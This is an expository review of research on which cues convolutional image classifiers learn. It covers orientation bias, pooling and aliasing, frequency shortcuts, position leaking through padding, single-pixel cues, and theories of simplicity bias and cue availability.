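People and many animals distinguish small tilts better near horizontal and vertical than near the diagonals. Horizontal and vertical edges are also the most common ones in photographs, so experience might cause the bias. In a network, the square pixel grid could also cause it. To separate these explanations, Henderson and Serences rotated the training photographs. They made three versions of ImageNet, a collection of roughly 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 object categories, with the pictures upright, tilted by 22.5 degrees or tilted by 45 degrees. A round mask with a soft edge hid the borders of the photographs, which would otherwise have added straight lines. For each version, they trained four copies of VGG-16, a 16-layer CNN, to name the objects.

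They then showed the networks patterns of known orientation, from 0 to 179 degrees in steps of one degree, made by filtering photographs so that only edges near one angle remained. For each unit they computed the Fisher information at each angle θ:

FI(θ) = (slope of the unit's average response at θ)² / (variance of its responses at θ)

A unit has high Fisher information at an angle if its response changes quickly as the pattern turns and varies little between patterns with the same orientation. The sum over a layer's units measures how well the layer can tell neighbouring angles apart.

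The preferred orientations followed the training images. In networks trained on upright photographs, the middle and deep layers distinguished angles best near horizontal and vertical. In networks trained on photographs tilted by 22.5 or 45 degrees, the peaks moved by the same angle. The preferences of individual units also shifted, so that the most units, and the most sharply tuned ones, preferred the orientations most common in training. Networks with random weights showed almost no preference, except a weak one for horizontal and vertical in their last layers, so the pixel grid may contribute a little. In a standard VGG-16 trained on ordinary photographs, however, the bias at the deepest layer was more than five times as large.

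The first four to six layers showed little or no bias, but when Henderson and Serences switched to fine, regular gratings, many units in the first layer preferred horizontal or vertical. The depth at which the bias appears thus depends partly on the test patterns. Sensitivity peaked about 5 degrees to either side of the common orientations and dipped exactly on them, because a sharply tuned unit's response changes fastest on either side of its preferred orientation and hardly at all at that orientation. The networks were mediocre classifiers, with the right category among their top five guesses about 60 percent of the time, possibly because Henderson and Serences had left out the usual random flips and rescaling to keep the orientations intact.

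A network pre-trained on photographs starts with many units for horizontal and vertical edges, so it should learn the horizontal and vertical training shapes quickly. But those units respond to edges, and the texture test needed a network that could ignore fine edges and go by the overall shape. Pre-training on photographs, which no one tried in these experiments, may therefore help less with the textured shapes than Stabinger and colleagues hoped.

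### Faint stripes of a single frequency

So far the stripes or shapes have been plain to see. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, hid them in noise and found that some standard networks miss patterns that a much simpler classifier picks up. Their pictures are 32 by 32 grey pixels, and each picture x is

x = ε·y·v + w

Here y is the label, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The vector v assigns a number to each of the 1,024 pixels, and the squares of these numbers add up to 1. In the main experiment, v is a regular stripe pattern of one frequency and orientation. The number ε sets the strength of the pattern. Pictures labelled +1 contain a faint copy of the stripes, and pictures labelled −1 contain the same stripes with light and dark swapped. The last term, w ~ N(0, σ²(I − vvᵀ)), is random noise with strength σ in every direction perpendicular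 to v and none along v.

With ε = 1 and σ = 3, the stripes change a typical pixel by about 0.03 while the noise changes it by about 3, so nobody could see the stripes. But multiplying each pixel by its value in v and adding the results gives the label, +1 or −1, exactly, because the noise has no component along v and cancels. Logistic regression can represent this solution because it is a weighted sum of pixels.

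It also learns it. Trained on 10,000 pictures and tested on 10,000 new ones, logistic regression was perfect or nearly so at every stripe frequency and every noise level. The CNNs did worse:

- LeNet failed at a few frequencies even without noise, and at more of them as the noise grew.
- VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet handled every frequency without noise. With σ = 3 they still got nearly 100 percent of their training pictures right, but on new pictures they did well only at certain frequencies, and DenseNet, one of the largest, only at a few.

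Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues present these accuracies as one map per network, with one point per stripe pattern. At the bad frequencies, the larger networks memorised the noise in the training pictures although a perfect rule was available. Logistic regression has only 1,025 adjustable numbers, too few to fit 10,000 pictures by memorising noise, which probably helps to explain its success. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the same large networks succeeded at other frequencies. The team did little tuning and used no explicit regularisation, the standard protection against memorising, so the absolute accuracies mean less than the differences between frequencies.

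### Why pooling hides some stripes

Their explanation is mainly pooling, which shrinks a feature map by combining neighbouring values. In a row of pixels with the finest possible stripes, 1, 0, 1, 0, averaging neighbouring pairs gives 0.5, 0.5, which erases the stripes. Keeping every second pixel without averaging gives 1, 1, which looks like an evenly bright row. This second effect is called aliasing. After the shrinking, a fine pattern and a coarse one can look the same, so noise at one frequency overlaps the signal at another.

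Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues turn this into a formula for the best accuracy that any classifier could reach after one pooling layer:

best accuracy = 1 − Q(√2·ε·γ / 2σ)

Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, and γ measures how much signal remains relative to the noise affecting it. If pooling averages pairs of neighbouring pixels in a row, and ε = 1 and σ = 3 as before, the formula gives the following results.

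| Pixels from one stripe to the next of the same colour | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 32 | over 99.9% |
| 16 | 95% |
| 8 | 79% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 2 | 50% |

This is too pessimistic for a real network, whose trained filters could remove the noise before pooling. But the team also argues that, in a simplified linear model where an ideal filter could recover every frequency equally well, training is still slower for frequencies that pooling weakens, because the noise elsewhere makes gradient descent oscillate. With a limited number of steps, the network may fit the noise first.

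The best evidence for the pooling explanation is that accuracy evened out across frequencies when the researchers removed the pooling layers and adjusted the last layer to match. This also counts against the idea that the networks were too complex, since removing pooling gives a network more adjustable weights. Pooling can't explain everything, though. LTS4, the researchers' group, notes in a blog post that all these networks have pooling yet succeed on very different sets of frequencies.

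### Predicting the preference before training

Training a network on every direction would take too long, and testing random directions reveals little, because a network does about equally well on nearly all of them. So Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues looked for a way to predict which directions a network learns easily without training it. They create many copies of the network with random weights and compute each copy's input gradient, a vector of how much the output changes when each pixel gets slightly brighter. If the gradients tend to point along a certain direction, copies that respond to that direction are common, and training should find one easily. They take the eigenvectors of the gradients' covariance matrix, rank them by how much the gradients vary along each, and call the ranked list the network's neural anisotropy directions.

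The ranking predicted accuracy, which fell steadily as the team placed the signal along the first direction on a network's list, then the second, and so on. Accuracy had not fallen steadily as stripe frequency rose, so it is only roughly true that networks learn coarse stripes more easily. ResNet-18's top-ranked directions, for example, mix several widely separated frequencies. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, the networks that did best on photographs, had the strongest directional biases.

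They also tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They marked every training picture with a weak signal that revealed its label, and left the test pictures clean. When the signal lay along the first directions on ResNet-18's list, the network relied on it and did very badly on the clean pictures. When the signal lay along the last directions, the network classified the clean pictures almost as well as it would have without the signal. The signal was equally strong in both cases and was always enough on its own to separate the training pictures, so whether the network used it depended on how well it suited the architecture. If a network in a toy experiment ignores a planted cue, the cue may just lie in a direction that this network is slow to use, and another network might learn it quickly.

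A second experiment reversed the order of the directions in all the training and test photographs, which scrambles the images without losing information. The networks still fitted the training photographs almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones, so their preferences seem to suit ordinary photographs well.

*What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) derives the ranking of directions from the network's equations. It uses a standard approximation, the neural tangent kernel, which treats a network as if its output changed in proportion to small changes in its weights. The approximation isn't guaranteed to hold for real networks, but CNNs did perform better on the directions it ranked first. All of these results are for data that one weighted sum can separate without label errors, which excludes stripes in a random position, the case where logistic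 regression failed on the 4-by-4 grid.

### Frequency shortcuts

The neural anisotropy directions come from the architecture. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, focus on the training images instead. They built 32-by-32-pixel images from stripe patterns and divided the frequencies into four bands from coarse to fine. They made four data sets, one for each band. Each had four classes, one of which contained only patterns from that band.

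ResNet18 learned to recognise the single-band class first in all four versions, usually within the first few steps, even when the band held only the finest patterns. Earlier work on regression, where a network predicts a number instead of a category, had found that networks learn coarse patterns before fine ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that in classification, networks learn the most distinctive frequencies first, whether coarse or fine. This is compatible with the pooling results, because a strong enough cue can apparently be learned even at a difficult frequency. The classes used by Wang and colleagues differed in an entire band of strong patterns, while the stripes of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues were one very faint pattern in heavy noise.

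Another class contained patterns from all four bands. When Wang and colleagues deleted two of the bands from the test pictures, the network's accuracy on this class changed by only one percentage point in two of the versions. A picture with only two bands doesn't fit the intended concept, "contains all four bands", so the network had learned only part of that concept. Wang and colleagues call a set of frequencies that is enough to identify one class a frequency shortcut.

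They then looked for the same thing in photographs from a ten-category subset of ImageNet. For each category, they removed one frequency at a time and kept the 5 percent of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most. Then they reduced every test picture to those frequencies. If a network still labels many of the zebra pictures as zebras, but also labels many other pictures as zebras, it probably relies on the frequencies alone. The table gives the share of the category's own pictures that get its label, followed by the share of all other pictures that do.

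| Network | "Container ship" | "Zebra" |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 54%, 19% | 80%, 12% |
| ResNet50 (larger) | 70%, 23% | 16%, 5% |
| VGG16 | 70%, 42% | 6%, 5% |
| ResNet18 trained with AugMix | 88%, 24% | 16%, 1% |
| ResNet18 trained with AutoAugment | 18%, 6% | 26%, 1% |

AugMix and AutoAugment randomly alter the training pictures to make the network more robust. AutoAugment weakened both shortcuts, while AugMix weakened the one for zebras and strengthened the one for ships. The larger ResNet50 mostly lost the zebra shortcut but gained one for airliners. ViT-B, a vision transformer rather than a CNN, also classified 92 percent of the ships correctly and 25 percent of the other pictures as ships, although the frequencies had been picked for a ResNet18. Wang and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts come from the data and that neither larger networks nor these training methods reliably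 prevent them.

The rates in the table imply only 50 test pictures per category, so small differences mean little. A picture with 95 percent of its frequencies missing is also unlike anything the network was trained on, so the network may default to one label. VGG16 called 42 percent of the other pictures ships, which seems partly due to this kind of default.

Their test on new pictures is also not very convincing. They collected art, sketches, toys and the like in ten categories related to the original ones, with horses in place of zebras. An answer for a horse counted as correct if the network labelled it "zebra". ResNet18 scored 3 percent on the horses, against an average of 37 percent over all categories, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that it recognised zebras by their stripes and not by their shape. But a network that had learned exactly what a zebra is would also score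 low on horses. Better evidence is their photograph of a person in zebra-patterned clothes, which the network labelled "zebra" with high confidence.

### Two patterns in one picture

Testing the claim that networks learn the easiest rule requires a measure of "easy" that doesn't depend on observing what they learn. Neural anisotropy directions are one such measure, because they can be computed before training. Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) use another in *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations*, based on how the images are generated.

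A cellular automaton draws a picture row by row. The first row is random, and a fixed table determines each later pixel from a few pixels in the row above. In the simplest case, each pixel is black or white and depends on three pixels above it, so the table has eight entries, one for each combination of the three. The network is trained to tell these pictures from copies with the pixels shuffled at random. Shuffling doesn't change the number of black and white pixels, so the network has to rely on patterns among neighbouring pixels.

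Lei and colleagues measure difficulty by what they call latent space entropy, the natural logarithm of the number of entries in the table:

S = (1 + k)·ln n

Here n is the number of values a pixel can take and 1 + k the number of pixels in the row above that determine it. The simplest case has S = ln 8, about 2.1. When trained on tables of growing size, VGG19, ResNet18 and GoogLeNet learned the easy ones almost perfectly, then began to fail fairly abruptly as S approached 10, or about 22,000 entries. A shortage of examples is an unlikely cause, since each of the 4,000 pictures, at 224 by 224 pixels, shows the table in use some 50,000 times.

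They then drew the left part of each picture with one table and the right part with another, so either part was enough to give the answer. GoogLeNet's accuracy followed that of the easier table, whichever side it was on and whether it covered half of the picture or a fifth. When the two tables were about equally hard, the network did worse than on the easier one alone, perhaps because each table covered a smaller area. In a separate test, they shuffled everything except a central square. As the square shrank, accuracy on a harder table fell steadily, while accuracy on an easy table held up until the square was almost gone.

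Lei and colleagues conclude from this that shortcut learning is unavoidable in CNNs, which goes further than the experiment supports. Both halves gave correct answers and neither was the intended one, so the experiment shows a preference for the easier pattern. That preference leads to a shortcut only when the easier pattern is also the wrong one. S is also an incomplete measure. All 256 of the simplest tables have the same S, yet VGG19 fell short of perfect on four of them when only its last layers were trained. It learned all 256 when the earlier layers were trained too.

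## Position, single pixels, colour and shape: which cue a network picks

### Stars and moons

Position and shape have no common scale of difficulty, unlike the two patterns in a cellular-automaton picture, which one formula could rank. Geirhos and colleagues ran a small experiment to see which of the two cues a network uses. They drew 2,000 pictures of a white star and 2,000 of a white moon, each 200 by 200 pixels. Stars appeared only in the top right and bottom left quarters, and moons only in the other two. The shifted test had 1,000 new pictures of each shape, with the shape placed anywhere at random.

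A fully connected network with three layers of 1,024 units classified every training picture correctly but only 51.0 percent of the shifted ones. That is no better than guessing, which would usually score between 48 and 52 percent on 2,000 pictures. A rule based on position alone would also score about 50 percent, so this test can't distinguish a network that follows position from one that can't classify shapes in new positions, whereas swapping the quarters would have done so.

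Position is an easy cue for this network because one weighted sum of the pixels separates the stars from the moons. If every pixel in the star quarters has a weight of +1 and every pixel in the moon quarters a weight of −1, all stars score above zero and all moons below it. Shape is much harder because, when a shape can appear anywhere, a weighted sum measures little more than the number of white pixels, as the group invariance theorem implies.

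Geirhos and colleagues also trained a CNN with three layers of 128 filters and global average pooling. It got 100 percent on both the training pictures and the shifted test, since the pooling discards location. But pooling preserves the amount of white, so the CNN may have used the difference in size between stars and moons rather than their shape. A test with randomised sizes would show whether it did, but their test randomised only position.

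### How a convolutional network can tell where things are

A CNN can learn to classify by position, although Geirhos and colleagues wrote that its design prevents it from taking this shortcut. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, trained a network to classify pictures by whether the same small patch was in the top left or bottom right corner. The network had a single convolutional layer with one 5-by-5 filter, followed by global max pooling, which keeps only the largest response anywhere in the picture. It learned the task perfectly.

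The information about position comes from the picture's border. In a single row of pixels, for example, a filter three pixels wide can output the value of the pixel to the right, so that the output at position 4 is the value of pixel 5. A white pixel at position 5 gives a 1 at position 4, but a white pixel at position 1 gives no 1, because the output has no position 0. The largest response, which pooling keeps, is therefore 0 if the white pixel is at the left edge and 1 if it is anywhere else.

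How much the output reveals about position depends on how the network handles the border. Zero padding, the usual method, adds just enough zeros around the picture to keep the output the same size, and the filter misses a white pixel at position 1. With no padding, the filter stays entirely inside the picture, so the output starts at position 2 and the filter misses white pixels at positions 1 and 2. Circular padding wraps the row around, so the 1 that zero padding loses appears at the far end of the output. Full convolution adds enough zeros for every part of the filter to pass over every pixel, so it misses none.

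Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether networks would use position in the picture when they didn't have to. They drew a red and a green square, each 4 by 4 pixels, on a black 32 by 32 pixel background. The network was meant to classify the pictures by whether red was to the left or right of green. In the 2,000 training pictures, the squares were always near the top for the first class and near the bottom for the second. The shifted test swapped these positions. They trained a four-layer CNN ten times with each kind of border.

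| Border | Ordinary test | Top and bottom swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Without padding, the network went by height alone and got almost every swapped picture wrong. Removing padding therefore made the effect worse, although people often blame padding for it. The networks in the last two rows had no access to height, so they had to learn the order of the colours, which they did imperfectly. Circular padding did worse than full convolution, probably because a square cut off at one edge reappears at the other, where it can reverse the apparent order.

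In a network with one small filter, the effect of the image's edge reaches only a few pixels inwards, but each layer of a deep network passes it further. Kayhan and van Gemert placed small photographs in opposite corners of a black square and added wider and wider black borders around it. ResNet-18 could still tell the corners apart with a border of 128 pixels. No point in a standard 224 by 224 pixel photograph is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the network can detect position everywhere. Networks pretrained on ordinary photographs could tell the corners apart at greater distances than networks with random weights, so normal training seems to strengthen the signal.

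Stopping the network from using position helped most when there were few training photographs. With 50 per ImageNet category, switching ResNet-50 to full convolution raised its accuracy from 26.4 to 31.1 percent. The difference mostly disappeared with the full training set. Kayhan and van Gemert accept that position can be a legitimate cue, since sofas tend to be at the bottom of photographs and the sky at the top.

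### One pixel against a photograph

Position was at least a property of the object. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, added cues that had nothing to do with the objects. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs to 224 by 224 pixels and made three versions:

- One pixel out of 50,176 had a new value. Its location and colour varied a little from picture to picture, around an average that depended on the category.
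- Some pixels turned black or white at random. The share was fixed for each category and lay between 3 and 6 percent.
- Every pixel became lighter or darker by a random amount, with a different average shift for each category.

They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-101, mostly starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and tested them on pictures with the right cue for the category, with another category's cue, and with no cue. With the right cue, both networks were almost perfect. With no cue, they fell to nearly 10 percent, the guessing level for ten categories, although ResNet-101 did somewhat better in the single-pixel version. With the wrong pixel or the wrong black and white specks, accuracy was at or below guessing level, because the networks gave the label that matched the cue. Three standard regularisation methods didn't change the pattern.

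Malhotra and colleagues ran this experiment to find out whether CNNs have an innate preference for shape, as people seem to, and they conclude that CNNs do not. But the experiment favoured the pixel. The same kind of network reached only about 90 percent accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10, so the pixel was the better predictor, and any learner trained for accuracy should have used it. It seems more surprising that the networks learned almost nothing else.

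This held even when Malhotra and colleagues first trained VGG-16 on unaltered photographs, where it reached nearly 90 percent accuracy, and then continued training on photographs with the pixel. Its accuracy fell to 0 percent with the wrong pixel and close to chance with none. In another run, only three of the ten categories had the pixel. The network reached nearly 90 percent on the other seven, but did worse than chance on the three when their pixel was missing. They interpret this as a failure to carry over what the network had learned from the seven. I think there is a less damning reading, because in training a picture without a pixel always belonged to one of the seven, so answering with one of the seven was correct.

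They also made the pixel unreliable. When it appeared in 90 percent of the training pictures, accuracy on clean pictures was about 70 percent, against 90 percent for a network that had never seen the pixel. Even when it appeared in 70 percent, accuracy was still lower than that network's. One likely reason is that pictures with little remaining error change the weights very little, as in the stripe calculation, where the change was proportional to the error. Once the network can classify pictures by the pixel, those that contain it have almost no error left, so the network learns little from them about airplanes or horses. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered accuracy on clean pictures.

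### Filters borrowed from the visual cortex

The same team then replaced the first layer of VGG-16 with 64 fixed Gabor filters, a standard model of cells in the early visual cortex of cats and monkeys. A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its border, so it responds to edges of one orientation and one range of widths. The 64 filters combined eight orientations, four stripe phases and two degrees of elongation. Training changed only the later layers.

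When the stripes in the filters were at least 4 or 5 pixels apart, the single pixel and the black and white specks made little difference to accuracy, whether the cue was right or wrong. The shift in brightness still had some effect. But accuracy on unaltered photographs dropped from about 95 to about 70 percent. Part of the drop may come from converting the pictures to grey and using filters of only one width at a time.

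The filters blurred away fine detail, including the pixel, but didn't give the network a preference for shape. Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that the network would rely on any planted cue large enough to pass through the filters. The remedy therefore depends on knowing roughly what the unwanted cue looks like.

### When the intended concept has no rival

Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy (2023), in *How Do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?*, trained CNNs to classify pictures by the brightness of a circle. Each grey picture, 128 by 128 pixels, contains one evenly grey circle among 50 to 70 small squares of random brightness. The classes alternate in bands of brightness, so a rule like "the lighter the circle, the more likely class 2" doesn't work. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), class 0 covers 0 to 30, 120 to 150 and 210 to 240. After 250,000 training pictures, a CNN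 with 16 to 32 filters per layer was 98.2 percent accurate, and one with two to six filters was 91.7 percent accurate. Always giving the same answer would have been about 35 percent accurate.

Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy then trained networks on pictures with the pixels scrambled, which destroys the circle's outline. The larger network still reached 97.6 percent accuracy and the smaller one 84.5. They conclude that the smaller network uses shape as well as brightness. But they trained separate networks on the scrambled pictures, so the smaller network's lower accuracy shows only that an outline makes the task easier for a small network. The scrambled task is solvable because even the smallest circle covers about 800 pixels and the largest square only 81, so the circle's grey is usually the most common brightness after the black background. A network can find it by counting pixels.

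Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, trained networks on 18 classes, each defined by a combination of layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), shape (one of three) and outline (clean or fuzzy), with 1,000 training pictures per class. No single property was enough to identify a class. The networks did very well when tested on pictures that differed in only one property. People found the task harder. When 150 of them sorted new pictures after seeing three examples per class, the majority answer was right 63 percent of the time, partly because the clean and fuzzy outlines were hard to tell apart. So networks can learn a combination of layout, shape and outline when no simpler cue is enough to classify the training pictures correctly.

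### Ten features in forty-five pairs

To compare cues fairly, an experimenter should make them equally good predictors. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, used ten features: three shapes (square, triangle, plus), three textures (banded, blocky, wavy) and four colours, each shown as a coloured circle. Each of the 45 possible pairs of features was a class, whose pictures showed both features side by side on black. They divided the classes into nine sets of five, so that each feature appeared once in each set, and trained a ResNet-18 on each set with 300 pictures per class.

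Suppose that in one set, class 1 is "plus and wavy" and class 2 is "blue circle and square". Either feature of a pair is enough to identify the class. Wolff and Wolff would then show the network a plus next to a blue circle and count the answer "class 1" as a preference for the plus. They did this for all 45 combinations with every network, over five training runs, and ranked the features by how often the network chose their class.

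The best predictor of a feature's rank was the number of pixels it covered. The features were grouped by size, with a shape, a colour and a texture in each group. When the large features were made small and the small ones large, the ranking reversed. Among features of equal size, there was no consistent preference for colour, shape or texture. Three other changes each lowered the blue circle's rank roughly linearly: varying its hue more from picture to picture, shifting its blue further towards the green of another circle, and leaving it out of more training pictures.

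They sum this up as a formula in which preference equals signal (pixel count) minus noise (variation, overlap with other features, and absence). The formula has no units or weights, so it can't be used to work out how much variation cancels how many pixels. Malhotra's experiment would be a good test for a version with units and weights, because the network there relied on a single pixel with little variation rather than on thousands of airplane pixels, which vary enormously from one photograph to the next.

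### Colour over shape, shape over texture

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, did find a fixed order. Each of their pictures shows one object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and there are 100 versions of each combination. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50, froze the networks, and measured how well a separately trained linear classifier could read the colour, shape or texture from the upper layers' activations, a technique called decoding.

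In untrained networks with random weights, colour was easiest to decode, then shape, then texture, and accuracy for all three was well above guessing level. Training on one property made that property easier to decode and the others harder, though accuracy for the others stayed above guessing level.

In the main test, two properties always went together (every triangle was red, every trapezoid orange and so on), so either one was enough to get the label right. The trained AlexNet represented colour almost perfectly and shape much less well, in some layers worse than before training. When shape and texture went together, it represented shape better. ResNet-50 gave the same order of colour, shape, then texture, which is also the order of how easily they could be decoded from the untrained networks. Hermann and Lampinen conclude that checking an untrained network takes little compute and can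 predict which cues it will use after training.

Wolff and Wolff's finding that colour, shape and texture were equal seems to contradict Hermann and Lampinen's result, but the two experiments used different kinds of features. In Wolff and Wolff's, each feature was a separate object with its own pixel count. In Hermann and Lampinen's pictures, colour, texture and shape belong to the same object and share its pixels, so it is unclear how to count the pixels that carry the shape. Every pixel of a red triangle is red, but only its outline distinguishes it from a trapezoid. If only the outline counts as shape, colour has more signal, and the two findings may be compatible. Nobody has tested this directly.

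### Easy and hard features

Hermann and Lampinen also measured how much accuracy a network loses by relying on an easy cue. They replaced pictures with lists of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 numbers held an easy feature that one weighted sum can extract. The other 16 held a hard feature that requires XOR, the function that logistic regression failed to learn on the stripes. The hard feature agreed with the label 90 percent of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did.

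A five-layer fully connected network used the hard feature when the easy one was a poor predictor. It shifted towards the easy feature as that feature became more predictive, and already preferred it when it was right 80 percent of the time, although the hard feature was right 90 percent of the time. If the two features make their errors independently, the best policy is to follow the hard one whenever they disagree. A network that follows the easy one instead loses up to ten points of accuracy, even on the ordinary test. This network had only 256 training examples, though, and might have found the hard feature with more.

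Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer fully connected network with a separate output for each of two features, so it had to learn both instead of relying on one. The easy feature is the value of one input, and the hard one is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one slowly, and ended up classifying new examples perfectly on both.

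The last layer before the outputs still looked as if the network had learned mainly the easy feature. Lampinen and colleagues measured the share of variance in this layer that each feature explains:

R² = 1 − (variance left over after predicting the activations from the feature) / (total variance)

The easy feature explained far more of the variation in the activations than the hard one. Plotted along the two directions of greatest variation, the activations formed two clusters that matched the value of the easy feature, with almost no trace of the hard one. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it, so the order of learning is only part of the cause.

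These networks didn't choose between cues for the same label, so the experiment doesn't directly test shortcuts. It does weaken the case for detecting shortcuts by looking at which cue dominates a network's activations, because the network may still be computing and using a harder cue. In Hermann and Lampinen's pictures, the network didn't need to learn both properties, so low decodability of shape is better evidence that the network neglected it. However, the experiment with zeros and ones was the only one in which they directly checked which feature the network relied on.

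### Rules and resemblance

In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) study how a network uses cues, as well as which ones it uses. A rule-based learner uses only the one property that matters, while an exemplar-based learner compares a new object with the ones it remembers on every property at once. In their example with invented words, a green object is a "dax" and a purple one is a "fep", whatever its shape, and the test object is always a green circle.

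| Training condition | Examples | Rule-based learner | Exemplar-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | depends on the cue it prefers | depends on the cue it prefers |
| Zero shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | undecided |

In the last condition, the two feps have different shapes, which tells a rule-based learner that shape doesn't matter. An exemplar-based learner sees only that the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep. Dasgupta and colleagues turn this into two measures:

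feature bias = accuracy under cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar bias = accuracy in zero shot − accuracy in partial exposure

A perfect rule-based learner has an exemplar bias of 0. A learner that is right in the zero-shot condition and guesses in the partial-exposure condition has a bias of 0.5. The first test used points in a plane, with one coordinate for each property and 300 points per class. Logistic regression scored zero, a purely similarity-based method scored high, and neural networks fell in between, with larger networks closer to the similarity-based method. In the paper's wider tests, which included images and text, standard networks relied more on some features than others and generalised by similarity.

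The input matters here as much as the learning method. Logistic regression served as the example of rule-following in this test because its two inputs were the two properties themselves. On the 4-by-4 stripes, the same method had only pixels as input, and it classified pictures by their overlap with the training pictures, which is a form of resemblance.

Dasgupta and colleagues also show that a single correlation doesn't fully describe how a cue and a label go together. In partial exposure, the correlation between the two properties is 0.58. Other mixtures of the same objects have the same correlation, yet networks trained on them treat the missing combination differently. Reporting only the share of pictures in which a cue agreed with the label therefore leaves out which combinations the network saw.

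### Simplicity

The best-known explanation for these results is simplicity bias, networks' tendency to learn the simplest sufficient cue and ignore the rest. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues measure a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a classifier's decision boundary needs when it uses only that cue. A linear cue separates the classes with one cut-off, while a "5-slab" cue, in which the classes alternate in five bands along a line, needs more pieces. Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy's brightness bands are a cue of this kind.

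They trained fully connected, convolutional and sequential networks on data with one simple cue and several complex ones, for instance one linear cue and several 5-slabs. Then they scrambled the cues in the test data, one kind at a time, and measured AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. AUC fell to 0.5 when they scrambled the simple cue but stayed at 1.0 when they scrambled all the complex ones, so the networks had ignored every complex cue. Adding further complex cues to the training data made no difference.

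The idea that networks prefer the simplest cue fits several of the experiments well. In the star and moon pictures, position is a linear cue and shape is not. Hermann and Lampinen's easy feature is also linear, unlike their hard one. But networks don't always use *only* the simplest cue. Hermann and Lampinen's network relied on the hard feature when the easy one was weak, and shifted gradually to the easy one as it became more reliable.

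A bigger problem is that simplicity in this sense does not explain some preferences. Wolff and Wolff reversed their ranking of features by changing the features' sizes, and a large square is no simpler than a small one. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used faint stripes that were all linear cues, yet CNNs missed some of them. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier work had no general definition of a feature and therefore relied on artificial data with obvious features. They supply a definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

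Simplicity can also matter when there is no shortcut. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), a network can do worse on one group of pictures than on another, equally common group just because the first is more complex for it.

### Predictivity and availability

A second explanation is that a network's choice of cue depends on both predictivity, which is how reliably the cue indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily the network can extract the cue from the picture. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes a way to generate data that varies either property while holding the other fixed. In its experiments, networks sometimes relied on a less predictive cue because it was more available. The paper also found that, on more natural pictures, standard vision networks use incidental features more than the statistics justify.

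A classifier can follow a large cue over a smaller, more reliable one. Suppose each picture has a patch of 100 pixels and a patch of 25 pixels, and each patch is either all light (+1) or all dark (−1). The colour of the large patch matches the label 80 percent of the time and that of the small patch 90 percent, with independent errors. A logistic regression that starts from zero first moves each weight in proportion to how much more often its pixel agrees with the label than disagrees, which is 0.6 for the large patch and 0.8 for the small one. The large patch then contributes 100 × 0.6 = 60 to the score and the small one 25 × 0.8 = 20. The classifier therefore follows the large patch whenever the two disagree, so its overall accuracy is only 80 percent.

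With more training, the classifier corrects its early preference for the large patch. The loss is lowest when the large patch has a total weight of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and the small one ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. The classifier then follows the small patch and is right 90 percent of the time. The patch sizes affect how long this takes but not the final weights. If both patches always match the label, training never corrects the early preference, and the large patch keeps four times the influence of the small one. Both cues also always match the label in Wolff and Wolff's pairs, which may be why pixel count mattered so much there.

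The theory in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* agrees with the linear case, implying that a linear network need not have a shortcut bias. It also implies that a network with one hidden layer of rectified units inevitably has one. So the hidden layer that lets a network solve XOR also gives it a lasting preference for available cues.

How available a cue is to the network explains more of the results than how simple the cue is. Availability explains the effects of patch size, the stripe frequencies that pooling weakens, and why a CNN can use position only when its borders leak position information. The explanation is circular if a cue counts as available just because the network learned it, so researchers need to measure availability before training, for example by decoding cues from untrained networks or by using neural anisotropy directions.

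*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) identifies shortcuts with the leading eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel, roughly the patterns that a linearised network learns fastest. When a shortcut was made to agree with the label more often, the paper's measure of its availability also rose. The measure therefore partly reflects predictivity, which makes the two seem harder to separate.

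The paper also concludes that when there are several shortcuts, the measure can't detect one that the network learns later than another. On Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs, the network could learn one shortcut faster than the true label, and that shortcut correctly had higher availability. But the land birds were so common that "it is a land bird" became another shortcut and affected how fast the network learned the true label.

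## Animal photographs: backgrounds and incidental marks

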